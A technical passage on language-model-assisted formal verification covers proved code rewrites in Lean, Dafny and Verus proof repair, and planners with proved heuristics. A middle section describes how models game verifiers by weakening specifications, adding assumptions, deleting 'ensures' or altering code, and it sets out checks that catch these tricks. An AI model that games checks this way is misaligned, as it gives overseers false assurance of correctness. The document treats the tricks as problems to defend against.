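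The system discards any rewrite that Alive2 cannot confirm, so it has the same limits as Alive2. Liao and colleagues removed some of those limits by having GPT-5.5 write Lean proofs instead. Their system, Trivet, first runs an ordinary program that splits the refinement claim into cases and proves the routine ones. The model proves the rest, and Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks, because a failed proof attempt does not show whether the rewrite is wrong or just hard to prove.

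Trivet settled 147 of 148 LLVM rewrites. It proved all 15 of the valid rewrites chosen because they were hard for Alive2, while Alive2 proved five of them within two hours. On 15 easy ones, Alive2 took under a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

One of Trivet's loop proofs shows how to avoid unrolling. The original code sets *x* = ⌊*n*/*a*⌋ and *q* = 0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. While *x* is at least *b*, it subtracts *b* from *x* and adds 1 to *q*, and at the end it returns *q*. The rewrite returns ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋ with a single division. The model supplied the loop invariant

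*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋.

With *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, *x* starts at 33 and *q* at 0, so both sides equal 8. Each pass adds 1 to *q* and subtracts 1 from ⌊*x*/*b*⌋, so *q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ stays at 8. When *x* falls below *b*, ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ is 0, so *q* must be 8. The argument works for any number of passes. Trivet so far handles only integer code and simple loops, without memory operations or floating-point numbers.

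### Replacing an exponential recursion with a table

Ye and colleagues go further and let the agent replace whole algorithms. One of their functions finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, the most numbers one can pick, in order, so that each is larger than the last. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the length is 3, from 2, 3, 4.

The original function goes through the list and, at each number, tries both taking it and skipping it. Write *H*(*l*, *p*) for the best length obtainable from the list *l* when the last number taken was *p*. For a list that starts with *x* and continues with *r*,

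*H*(*x*::*r*, *p*) = max(1 + *H*(*r*, *x*), *H*(*r*, *p*)) if *p* < *x*, and *H*(*r*, *p*) otherwise.

*H* is 0 for an empty list. If the function has not taken a number yet, it may take the next one, whatever its value. On an increasing list of *n* numbers, the function explores 2ⁿ branches, or about a billion for 30 numbers.

The agent's version works backwards through the list and stores, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts with it.

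| Number | Larger numbers after it, with their stored lengths | Stored length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 4 (length 1) | 2 |
| 5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5 (length 1), 3 (length 2), 4 (length 1) | 3 |

Each number's stored length is 1 plus the best length among the larger numbers that follow it. The answer is the largest entry, 3. For 30 numbers, the function looks up 465 entries in total. Over the 261 test inputs, the running time fell from 1.424 seconds to 319 microseconds, a speedup of about 4,468 times.

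The proof has to connect two quite different computations. Let *T*(*l*) be the table for the list *l*, and let *Q*(*T*(*l*), *p*) be the largest stored length among numbers greater than *p*, or 0 if there are none. The agent proved the lemma

*Q*(*T*(*l*), *p*) = *H*(*l*, *p*) for every list *l* and every *p*,

including the case where the function has taken no number yet. The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list both sides are 0. For *x*::*r* with *p* < *x*, the table's answer is the larger of the new entry, 1 + *Q*(*T*(*r*), *x*), and the best older entry, *Q*(*T*(*r*), *p*). By the induction hypothesis these equal 1 + *H*(*r*, *x*) and *H*(*r*, *p*), and the larger of the two is *H*(*x*::*r*, *p*). If *p* is at least *x*, neither side can use *x*, and both reduce to the answer for *r*.

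The lemma has to hold for every *p*, although the final theorem needs only the case where the function has taken nothing. Induction on that case alone would fail, because taking *x* leads to *H*(*r*, *x*), which the restricted hypothesis doesn't cover. Finding a generalisation like this is often harder than finding the faster algorithm, so an agent may do better with a slightly slower rewrite that it can prove.

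### Speedups in functions and in whole applications

Ye and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, all 189 functions of Verina, a Lean benchmark. They required each new version to return the same output as Verina's reference implementation on every input the task allows, and did not use Verina's written specifications. Codex produced a faster version, with a proof that it met this requirement, for 156 functions. The geometric mean speedup over all 189 was 1.851 and the median was 1.117, with functions that were not improved counted as a speedup of 1.

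A few very large gains pull the mean above the median. The largest, 128,292-fold, came from replacing a repeated sum with a formula, and it alone raises the geometric mean by about 6%. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast. An equivalence proof does not cover speed, so speedups have to be measured, and small ones are easy to confuse with noise. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which timing 500 pairs of identical programs gave an average apparent speedup of 1.12, about the same as their own median. They therefore alternated the original and rewritten versions in nine paired trials on a single processor core.

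Verina's reference implementations are written for simplicity rather than speed, so they leave plenty to improve. To test more realistic software, Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. The optimising agent then chose which functions to rewrite in 17 translated applications and produced 92 proved rewrites, for example by removing duplicates with a hash set instead of repeatedly filtering a list. The table shows median speeds for the functions and geometric means for 51 application scenarios, where a value below 1 means slower.

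| Comparison | Functions faster | Median function speed | Scenarios faster | Mean application speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised Lean against translated Lean | 92 of 92 | 1.402 | 47 of 51 | 1.120 |
| Optimised Lean against original program | 15 of 92 | 0.217 | 3 of 51 | 0.148 |
| Translated Lean against original program | 12 of 92 | 0.120 | 3 of 51 | 0.132 |

By geometric mean, the functions became 1.864 times as fast, but the applications only 1.120 times. A faster function shortens only its own share of the running time. If the rewritten functions account for 23% of the total, making them 1.864 times as fast speeds up the application by

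1/(0.77 + 0.23/1.864) ≈ 1.12.

The agent chose its targets based on the source code and the call structure. It might have chosen better ones by measuring where each application spends its time, but Ye and colleagues have not yet compared the two approaches.

The optimised applications still ran at about a seventh of the speed of the originals, which is too slow to replace them. But the results show that an agent can find and prove useful rewrites in code with the structure of real software. To be useful in production, the method would have to work on code that is already fast.

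### Specialising with a guard

Many functions receive mostly one kind of input, and a version written for that kind can be much faster. If tests are the only check on the new version, showing an agent the expected inputs is risky, because it can hard-code the answers for those inputs and fail on everything else. An equivalence proof removes that risk. The agent can still use what it knows about the inputs by writing a guarded replacement, which runs the fast version on the expected kind of input and the original on everything else.

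The agent writes a specialised function *g* and a condition *P* that a program can test. It proves ∀*x*, *P*(*x*) → *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), and then defines

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*), and *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) otherwise.

Then *h* equals *f* on every input, because the proof about *g* applies where *P* holds and *h* runs *f* everywhere else. For the longest increasing subsequence, *P* could be "every number is larger than the one before", and *g* could return the length of the list.

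Testing *P* takes time on every call. Suppose *f* takes 100 microseconds, *g* takes 10 and the test takes 5. A call then takes 15 microseconds if *P* holds and 105 if it doesn't, so the guard saves time on average when *P* holds for more than about 5.6% of calls. If the callers guarantee *P*, a developer can drop the test and use *g* alone, but the program is then correct only if every caller ensures *P*.

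Ye and colleagues hid the timing inputs from the agent, so their speedups do not come from tailoring the code to those inputs. Some rewrites still resemble guarded replacements. For example, one function computes powers of ten with a loop, and the agent's version returns immediately when the exponent is zero. That version ran 9.29 times as fast as the original on inputs that included that case.

### From the original program to the running code

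The equivalence proof shows that two Lean functions behave the same, but a user cares whether the machine code behaves like the original program it replaces. Tests support the match between the original program and the first Lean function, and the match between the second Lean function and the machine code depends on trusting the compiler.

AQUEDUCT creates the first link. Three agents translate each program independently, and three others write tests, partly by looking for inputs on which the translations disagree. An ordinary program picks the translation that agrees best with the original. It then accepts a repair only if the repair fixes a failing test without breaking a passing one. This process resembles the loop that keeps the last checked version, but it uses tests instead of a sound checker.

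Across 40 programs, including the 17 that Ye and colleagues optimised, the translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed (16,345 of 18,642). A single agent reached 68.17%. The translation of the file archiver 7-Zip passed only 62.74%. Passing the generated tests is also limited evidence that a translation is faithful, because those tests caught just over half of the 190 faults that Ye and colleagues planted in 25 of the original programs. If a translation drops a rare command-line option, every later rewrite will also lack it, even though the proof that the rewrite matches the translation is valid.

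For the second link, the acceptance procedure prevents the agent from proving a result about code other than the code that will run. It copies the agent's definitions and proof into a fresh copy of the project and requires the original functions to remain byte-for-byte identical. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agent can't assume the result by adding it as an axiom. It rejects annotations that make the compiler run different code from the code in the theorem. It also rejects a Lean command that settles a proof step by running compiled code, because the kernel would then accept the compiler's answer without checking it.

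The third link is compilation. The kernel checks definitions in Lean's logic, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the two versions behave differently. A verified compiler can reduce this risk. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs in Lean. A proved checker examines a certificate for each optimisation, and if it rejects the certificate, Axon continues compiling without that optimisation. The parts that read the source text and print the assembly code remain unverified (*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, 2026).

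Ye and colleagues suggest a shorter chain for some Rust programs. The tool Aeneas translates a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could rewrite the Rust code, translate the old and new versions, and prove that the two translations are equal. The new code would run at Rust's speed, but Aeneas would have to be added to the trusted base.

### Where equality is unavailable or too strict

A Lean proof that two functions are equal shows that they return the same values, including any exceptions and state changes defined in Lean, but not that they take the same time to run. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same answer as one that always reads to the end, but its running time can reveal how much of a guess was right.

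The method does not yet cover file and network operations, because Lean does not define what they do. Suppose a program reads a configuration file twice and an agent rewrites it to read the file once. The two versions behave the same only if nobody edits the file between the reads. Ye and colleagues propose modelling such a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it makes and the results it returns. It would then be possible to prove that two of these functions are equal, but requiring equality would rule out the change from two reads to one. Allowing that change would require a weaker relation than equality, and someone would have to decide which requests matter.

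Concurrency raises a similar problem. Adding 1 to a shared counter twice has the same final effect as adding 2 once, but another thread might read the counter between the two additions. A proof would have to compare every sequence of events that other threads can observe.

A proof about floating-point programs can require equal results, but this is often too strict. The optimised Mandelbrot loop computes 2*xy* as (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*², which reuses squares it has already computed. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. With *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.01, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round (*x* + *y*)² from 1.0201 to 1.02, and the new formula would give 0.0199 instead of 0.02. Most users would accept this difference, but it would make an equality proof impossible.

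The natural remedy is to prove that the results are close, for example that the relative error stays below 1%. Somebody then has to write a specification again, because they must choose a tolerance that callers can accept. Exact equality is preserved across a chain of rewrites, but approximation errors can accumulate. If each rewrite is only within 1% of the one before, ten rewrites can drift by more than 10%. The system should therefore compare every candidate with the original *f*, not with the incumbent.

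## Repairing code and proofs against a fixed specification

A program with a bug cannot serve as its own specification, because an equivalence proof would preserve the bug. Repair needs a separate statement of what the program should do, and a verifier such as Dafny or Verus to check the program against it. The model then works in a loop:

1. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification and lists the obligations (individual claims) that it could not prove.
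2. The model reads the list and changes the proof, the code or both.
3. An ordinary program confirms that the model has changed only what it is allowed to change.
4. The verifier runs again. If it proves everything, the loop returns the program. If the attempts run out, the loop reports failure.

The repair loop usually doesn't start from a valid version, as the loop for shortening proofs does, so it may return nothing. Anything it returns meets the specification if the verifier is sound and step 3 works. Step 3 is necessary because the model often edits the file that contains the specification.

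### Repairing a loop invariant

This Dafny method adds up the first *n* odd numbers. Its postcondition, after the word `ensures`, requires the total to be *n*².

```
method SumOdd(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * i
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny cannot prove it yet. Dafny doesn't know how many times a loop will run, so it relies on loop invariants, which must hold before the first pass and after every pass. The model has proposed *s* = *i*², which creates three obligations:

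- The invariant holds at the start. It does, because 0 = 0².
- Each pass preserves it. This is also true, because *i*² + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)².
- When the loop stops, the invariant implies the postcondition. Dafny cannot prove this.

At the end of the loop, Dafny can infer only that *s* = *i*² and that *i* is at least *n*. These facts allow states that no run reaches, such as *n* = 3 and *i* = 5, where *s* would be 25 instead of 9. The model repairs the proof by adding `invariant i <= n`. Each pass preserves this invariant too, because the loop continues only while *i* is less than *n*. Dafny can now conclude that *i* = *n* at the end, so *s* = *n*².

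Suppose instead that the loop condition had been `i <= n`. The loop would run one extra time, and for *n* = 0 the method would return 1. The model would have to change the code, because the postcondition would be false and no invariant could make the method verify.

An error message often doesn't show which kind of repair is needed. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, list four possible causes of a failed obligation: the statement is false, the invariant is too weak, the proof lacks a fact, or the solver has too much to process at once. In their workflow, Claude Code develops the proofs under human supervision and tests its invariants before trying to prove them. A tool runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and flags any invariant it finds to be false. It also alters the states from those runs, looking for one that satisfies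 the invariants but leads to a violation, like *n* = 3 and *i* = 5 above. Wesselink and colleagues also used the tool on seven obligations that still failed after every attempt to help the solver, and all seven statements were false.

### What the model may change

In proof repair, the model may add only annotations, such as invariants, assertions and lemmas, which have no effect when the program runs. In program repair, it may also change the code. Replacing the whole loop in `SumOdd` with `s := n * n` would be an excellent program repair but useless as a proof repair, because the original code would remain unproved.

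The model is not allowed to change the specification in either case. The table shows five ways to make a verifier accept `SumOdd` without solving the task.

| Change | Why it passes | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the postcondition to `s >= 0` | The new claim is trivial | Compare the specifications |
| Add the precondition `n == 0` | The method no longer has to work for other inputs | Compare the specifications |
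| Replace the loop with `s := n * n` during proof repair | The new code is correct | Compare the code without annotations |
| Add `assume s == n * n` at the end | The verifier takes the statement as true | Reject added assumptions |
| Add an endless loop at the end | The method never returns a wrong answer | Require a proof that every loop ends |

A model asked only to add invariants may also change the code. In an example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a model changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. Annotations belong in many places, so most systems let the model write out the whole program again, which lets it alter the code. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's version and requires the rest to be identical to the original. According to Banerjee and colleagues, earlier systems used cruder checks, and undetected cheating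 inflated some published success rates.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a system that produces training data for models that write Verus proofs. In one case a model deleted the word `ensures`, which added the postconditions to the list of preconditions above them, so they were assumed instead of proved.

VeruSyn detects changes to the specification by hashing syntax trees. It parses both the original program and the new version, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every node of each function's specification. A leaf's hash comes from its text, and any other node's hash combines its type with the hashes of its children. Any change to the specification's syntax tree therefore changes the hash at the top, but adding a line break does not. VeruSyn rejects the output if any original function is missing or its specification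 has a different hash. The model can still add functions, such as helper lemmas.

The comparison also has to cover the definitions that a specification uses. If a postcondition requires `sorted(result)`, a model could leave that line unchanged and redefine `sorted` to be true of every list. Wesselink and colleagues lock the specification and every definition it depends on, including those in libraries, and the user has to confirm any change.

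Added assumptions need a separate check, because an `assume` statement looks like any other annotation. Verus has several keywords that make it accept a claim without proof, and the original program may already contain some, so VeruSyn checks only for new ones. In Lean, allowing only the three standard axioms serves the same purpose. Newer versions of Verus counter the last trick in the table by requiring a reason why each loop ends, such as a number that gets smaller with every pass.

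Another approach is to never let the model write out the specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a template with gaps for the code and proof, and inserted the answers themselves. A model could still comment out the specification between two gaps by starting a comment in the first and ending it in the second. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this trick, but no model used it.

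These checks matter most when developers train a model on the outputs that pass. Suppose a model writes valid proofs for 10 of 100 programs and cheats its way past the verifier on another 20. Without the checks, two thirds of its new training examples would teach it to cheat. The VeruSyn paper warns that models trained this way cheat more and more, and reports that small models are especially prone to it.

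With the filter in place, VeruSyn produced 6.9 million verified programs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these programs and 4,557 examples from a coding agent's logs solved 39% of 560 proof tasks from real Rust systems within 100 attempts. Five rounds of repair using Verus's error messages raised this to 49%, though the repair rounds also allowed 500 more attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reached 54% under the same conditions but cost $39.24 per task, compared with $0.61 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

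### How DafnyPro repairs proofs

DafnyPro gives the model up to ten attempts at each program. When an attempt fails because the loop does not preserve some invariants, DafnyPro removes those invariants and runs Dafny again. For example, a model might add `s < n * n` to `SumOdd`. The last pass through the loop makes `s` equal to `n * n`, so the invariant fails, but the proof doesn't need it. Removing it means the model doesn't have to use more attempts trying to fix it. If the remaining invariants are not enough, DafnyPro puts the removed ones back in case the model can fix them.

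DafnyPro also supplies eight general hints. One is to assert that the part of an array from its start to its full length is the whole array, because Dafny's solver may not use this obvious fact until someone states it.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DafnyPro verified 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, about 16 percentage points more than the same model did with only Dafny's error messages. The hints contributed 10.0 points and pruning 3.2. Another 3.6 came from repairing 70 benchmark programs that did not compile because removing their annotations had damaged the code. Banerjee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that verified 68% of a held-out set in five attempts.

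Newer models need less help of this kind. *AxDafny* (2026) reports verifying 725 of the 782 DafnyBench programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no library of hints. But DafnyBench mostly tests whether a model can restore missing annotations, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that it does not test proofs that span a whole repository. AxDafny verified only 28.0% of the hard problems in a new competitive programming benchmark.

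### Splitting a proof into lemmas

For longer proofs, the model has to find intermediate claims first. Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Code-Prover, an 8-billion-parameter model for Lean, to split a goal into lemmas and then prove them. The system accepts a split only if Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the goal and random tests find no counterexample to any of them. Without the tests, a split containing a false lemma could pass Lean's check, because a false statement implies anything, and the system would waste computation trying to prove that lemma.

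The system ranks the valid splits by how much simpler they make the problem. Let *d*(*G*) be the number of logical and program operators in the goal *G*. The score for lemmas *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ is

*S* = max(0, 1 − *T* log(Σ exp(*d*(*L*ᵢ)/*T*))/*d*(*G*)),

where *T* controls how much the smaller lemmas count. The logarithmic term is close to the size of the largest lemma, so a split scores well only if every lemma is much simpler than the goal. For the function that finds the number appearing once in a list, the goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With *T* = 1, the logarithmic term is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

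Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.3% of 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, and 62.0% of 427 tasks across three benchmarks. The best competing system proved 23.8% overall, but the systems did not have equal computing power. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model without special training for this task, provides fairer evidence that splitting helps. It proved 20.1% of Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% with the splitting procedure, though the search also gave it more attempts.

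AlgoVeri supplies specifications without programs, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the programs and checked them by hand. Random tests still found counterexamples for 14 of the 77 tasks. Proof repair could not have solved these 14, because the program or its specification was wrong. Of the remaining tasks, the system proved 48 and left 15 undecided.

### Splitting a program and putting it back together

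Sometimes the structure of the code makes the proof hard. For example, a program might find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list by trying every start in an outer loop and every end in an inner loop. The inner loop's invariants then have to cover the current start as well as all the earlier ones.

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) presents Prometheus, a system that temporarily rearranges such programs. A language model moves the inner loop into a separate method with its own precondition and postcondition. The system verifies the two methods separately, then the model merges them and carries the annotations back to the original structure.

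The restored version has to pass two checks. Dafny must verify it against the original specification, and its code without annotations must be the same as the original code. If both succeed, the temporary version need not have been equivalent to the original, because the final proof doesn't depend on it. Prometheus makes the first check, but Wang and colleagues rely on a language model for the merge and describe no mechanical comparison with the original code. If the merge changed the code, the result would still meet the specification, but the original program would remain unproved. DafnyPro's comparison would detect such a change.

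On 22 array-processing tasks, Prometheus verified 19 (86%), while the same model with only Dafny's error messages verified 15 (68%). All four additional successes involved nested loops. In a test on eight programs, Prometheus verified seven when the new method containing the inner loop received the whole list, but five when it received only the part it needed. When the method received only that part, the proof had to relate facts about it back to the whole list, which was often difficult.

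### Reducing the number of assumptions

A proof that contains assumptions can still be a useful draft if the developer keeps track of them. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Rust, in which each item links to the next and previous items. Over four phases, the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11.

Most of the reduction, 44 statements, came from one phase that mainly changed how the proof recorded intermediate results. When a method changes the list several times, Verus can lose facts about the earlier states. Claude saved those facts in ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, so later steps could use them.

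Verus's final report was "45 verified, 0 errors", even though 11 assumptions remained. All 11 concern the unproved claim that following the links a given number of times leads to the right position in the list, so the whole result is conditional on that claim. Antoneac and colleagues' earlier handwritten version had only nine `assume` statements, but it also had three unproved lemmas and a much weaker specification. A count of assumptions shows progress only if the specification stays the same. Here Claude had also written the formal specification from an informal description, so a person would have to review that as well as the assumptions.

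### From specifications to verified programs

In the hardest version of the task, called vericoding, the model receives only a specification and writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in 2025, usually with five attempts per task. The higher figures in the table, which people often quote, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
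|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Some of these successes were easier than intended, since about 9% of those that the researchers inspected had specifications that were too weak.

Later results use other benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. *P³* (2026) tested agents that plan the program and its proof together, since a slightly different program can be much easier to prove. On AlgoVeri in Lean, planning both together raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 35.1% to 40.3%, a difference of four tasks.

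Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify Dafny versions of 37 published algorithms, in over 74,000 lines. One is the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof for it, and theirs took 14 days. Verifying Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a graph, took one day. The human only chose that problem and monitored progress, although Claude could draw on an existing proof in Isabelle. The models' training data probably included descriptions of all these algorithms, so unfamiliar software may be harder to verify.

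For whole repositories, *Vero* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every specification. If an agent proves nine out of ten, its code may still satisfy the tenth, or it may violate it.

### Ordinary code without a specification

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents BMC-Agent, which looks for defects in C and Rust code that has no formal specification. Language-model agents infer a specification for each function and choose what to check. A bounded model checker then searches for violations in all runs up to a fixed length. The agents decide whether each counterexample shows a real defect, and refine the specification where necessary.

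BMC-Agent was evaluated on finding defects, not repairing them, but its counterexamples could guide a repair. For the faulty version of `SumOdd`, a counterexample would show that the method returns 1 for *n* = 0. A model could fix the loop condition, and the checker could confirm the fix for all runs up to the bound. The system would have to freeze the inferred specification before the repair, because the agents could otherwise remove the counterexample by adding the precondition *n* > 0.

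## Learned guidance inside a planner that is proved correct

A planner can also build the plan itself and use the model only to guide its search. The plan is then valid for the task the planner solved, however good or bad the guidance was.

Bad advice only slows the planner down if the advice just changes the order of the search, because the planner can still reach every possibility eventually. But if the planner uses the advice to discard possibilities, it can lose the best plan, or every plan.

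### Estimating the distance to the goal

Advice is usually a heuristic, a function *h* that estimates the cost of getting from a state *s* to the goal. The simplest way to use it is greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python functions. They requested 25 functions for each domain and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. With the functions that DeepSeek R1 wrote, their planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 with FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic. Nobody proved anything about these functions, and 8.5% of R1's attempts crashed on every training task, but the plans were still valid because the planner built the plans itself.

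An infinite estimate does more than reorder the search, because it marks a state as a dead end. A planner that discards such states can miss the only plan if the estimate is wrong. Corrêa and colleagues remind the model in their prompt to return finite estimates for solvable states, but tests on example tasks cannot confirm that it always does.

Greedy search also gives no guarantee about the length of the plan. In the lift example, it could return the eight-action plan although seven actions are enough.

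### A* search and admissible heuristics

A* search can guarantee a cheapest plan. For each state *s* it has found, it records *g*(*s*), the cost of the cheapest path to *s* found so far, and it always continues from the state with the lowest

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*).

The planner generates every state that one action can reach from the selected state and adds the new ones to its queue. If it finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already processed, it puts that state back in the queue. It stops when it selects a goal state.

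The guarantee requires an admissible heuristic, which means one that never overestimates. If *h*\*(*s*) is the true cost of the cheapest plan from *s*, then *h*(*s*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) must hold for every *s*. Suppose the cheapest plan costs *C*\*. Until A* selects a goal state, its queue always contains some state *s* that lies on a cheapest plan and that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost. For that state,

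*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) ≤ *g*(*s*) + *h*\*(*s*) = *C*\*.

If A* reaches a goal state by a suboptimal plan, that state's *f* is above *C*\*, so A* selects *s* first and cannot return that plan.

Checking admissibility directly would require knowing *h*\*, which is what the planner is trying to find. But admissibility follows from two conditions that concern only one state or one action at a time:

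- *h*(*s*) = 0 for every goal state *s*.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever action *a*, with cost *c*(*a*), leads from *s* to *s*′. This condition is called consistency.

To see why, take any plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ that passes through the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₖ. Applying consistency to one action after another gives

*h*(*s*₀) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *h*(*s*₁) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂) + *h*(*s*₂) ≤ … ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + … + *c*(*a*ₖ) + *h*(*s*ₖ).

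The last state is a goal state, so *h*(*s*ₖ) = 0 and *h*(*s*₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest.

### A lower bound for the lift

Pereira and colleagues give a heuristic for the lift domain that meets both conditions:

*h* = 2|*W*| + |*R*| + |*F*|.

*W* is the set of waiting passengers, who each still have to board and leave. *R* is the set of passengers aboard, who only have to leave. *F* is the set of floors, other than its current one, where the lift still has to collect or deliver someone. A floor counts once, however many passengers need it.

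Every action costs 1, so consistency means that no action may lower *h* by more than 1. A move can remove only one floor from *F*, the one where the lift arrives. Boarding lowers a passenger's contribution to *h* from 2 to 1, and leaving lowers it from 1 to 0. Neither changes *F*, because both happen at the current floor, which *F* already excludes. When everyone has arrived, all three sets are empty, so *h* is 0.

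The table follows the seven-action plan.

| After this action | *W* | *R* | *F* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start, lift at 0) | A, B | none | 1, 2, 3 | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
| move to 1 | A, B | none | 2, 3 | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 |
| A boards | B | A | 2, 3 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| move to 2 | B | A | 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| B boards | none | A, B | 3 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| move to 3 | none | A, B | none | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
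| A leaves | none | B | none | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B leaves | none | none | none | 0 |

The estimate at the start is 7, so no plan can have fewer than seven actions, and this one is optimal. Each action lowers *h* by 1, so *f* stays at 7. In the eight-action plan, the lift delivers A first and then returns to floor 2 for B. That return removes floor 2 from *F* but puts floor 3 back, so *h* stays at 3 while *g* rises, and *f* goes from 7 to 8.

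### How LeanPlan produces heuristics and proofs

LeanPlan, published in October 2026, has a coding agent find heuristics like this one and prove in Lean that they are admissible. An ordinary program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the heuristic, a proof of the two conditions, and a set of assumption checks.

The assumption checks are necessary because PDDL allows tasks that make no sense. For example, the lift heuristic assumes that each passenger has one destination, but a task file could list two. LeanPlan runs the checks before each search and does not use the heuristic on a task that fails them. In Floortile, a domain about robots painting tiles, the checks exposed an error in a competition task. The task listed one tile as both occupied and clear, so a second robot could have moved onto it.

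When the agent stops, a separate controller rejects any new axioms or skipped proofs and rebuilds the translated domain, the proofs and the planner. It also requires the assumption checks to accept every training task, which prevents the agent from adding assumptions that exclude the difficult ones.

A heuristic can be proved admissible and still be useless. One that always returns 0, for example, never overestimates but gives the search no guidance. The controller therefore also compares LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without machine-checked proofs. LeanPlan must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and process fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

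Some heuristics depend on calculations that nobody has proved correct. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, LeanPlan computes tables of shortest distances with an ordinary search program. It checks that each table has the properties the proof requires, such as distances that fall by at most one per move. If a table fails the check, LeanPlan replaces it with a table of zeros, which weakens the guidance but keeps the heuristic admissible.

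Once the controller accepts a heuristic, LeanPlan can use it on new tasks without calling the model or proving anything further. Other theorems, which apply to every domain, show that any plan the search returns is valid and optimal.

### What the proved heuristics achieved

Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition and on three new domains that the model could not have seen in public training data. Each planner had five minutes of processor time per task.

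| Planner | Competition tasks solved (of 900) | New tasks solved (of 270) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion without guidance | 157 | 9 |
| LeanPlan without guidance | 154 | 8 |
| Scorpion, recommended settings | 221 | 51 |
| LeanPlan with the agent's heuristics | 281 | 67 |

The first two rows compare the planners' basic machinery. LeanPlan solved nearly as many tasks as Scorpion, although its search took about 1.5 times as long on the competition tasks that both solved. The proofs don't slow LeanPlan, because the compiled program never runs them.

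Much of LeanPlan's lead comes from Spanner, a domain in which a worker can only walk towards a gate, collecting single-use spanners on the way to tighten the nuts there. LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks and Scorpion solved 30. The agent's heuristic recognises a dead end as soon as too few spanners remain within reach. In the other competition domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191. Scorpion did better in four of these domains, including the lift domain, where it solved 40 tasks and LeanPlan 37. A heuristic that is proved never to be too high may still guide the search less well than another admissible heuristic.

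The proof matters most on large tasks, which the agent could not test. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

Producing a heuristic and its proof cost US$17.30 per domain on average and took about 70 minutes. The agent tried about ten versions in that time. It ran only once per domain, so the experiment does not show how much results vary between runs.

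LeanPlan's assumption checks rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three, which accounts for its one-task lead in that domain. The checks had accepted every training task, so a more varied training set might have shown that the assumptions were too narrow.

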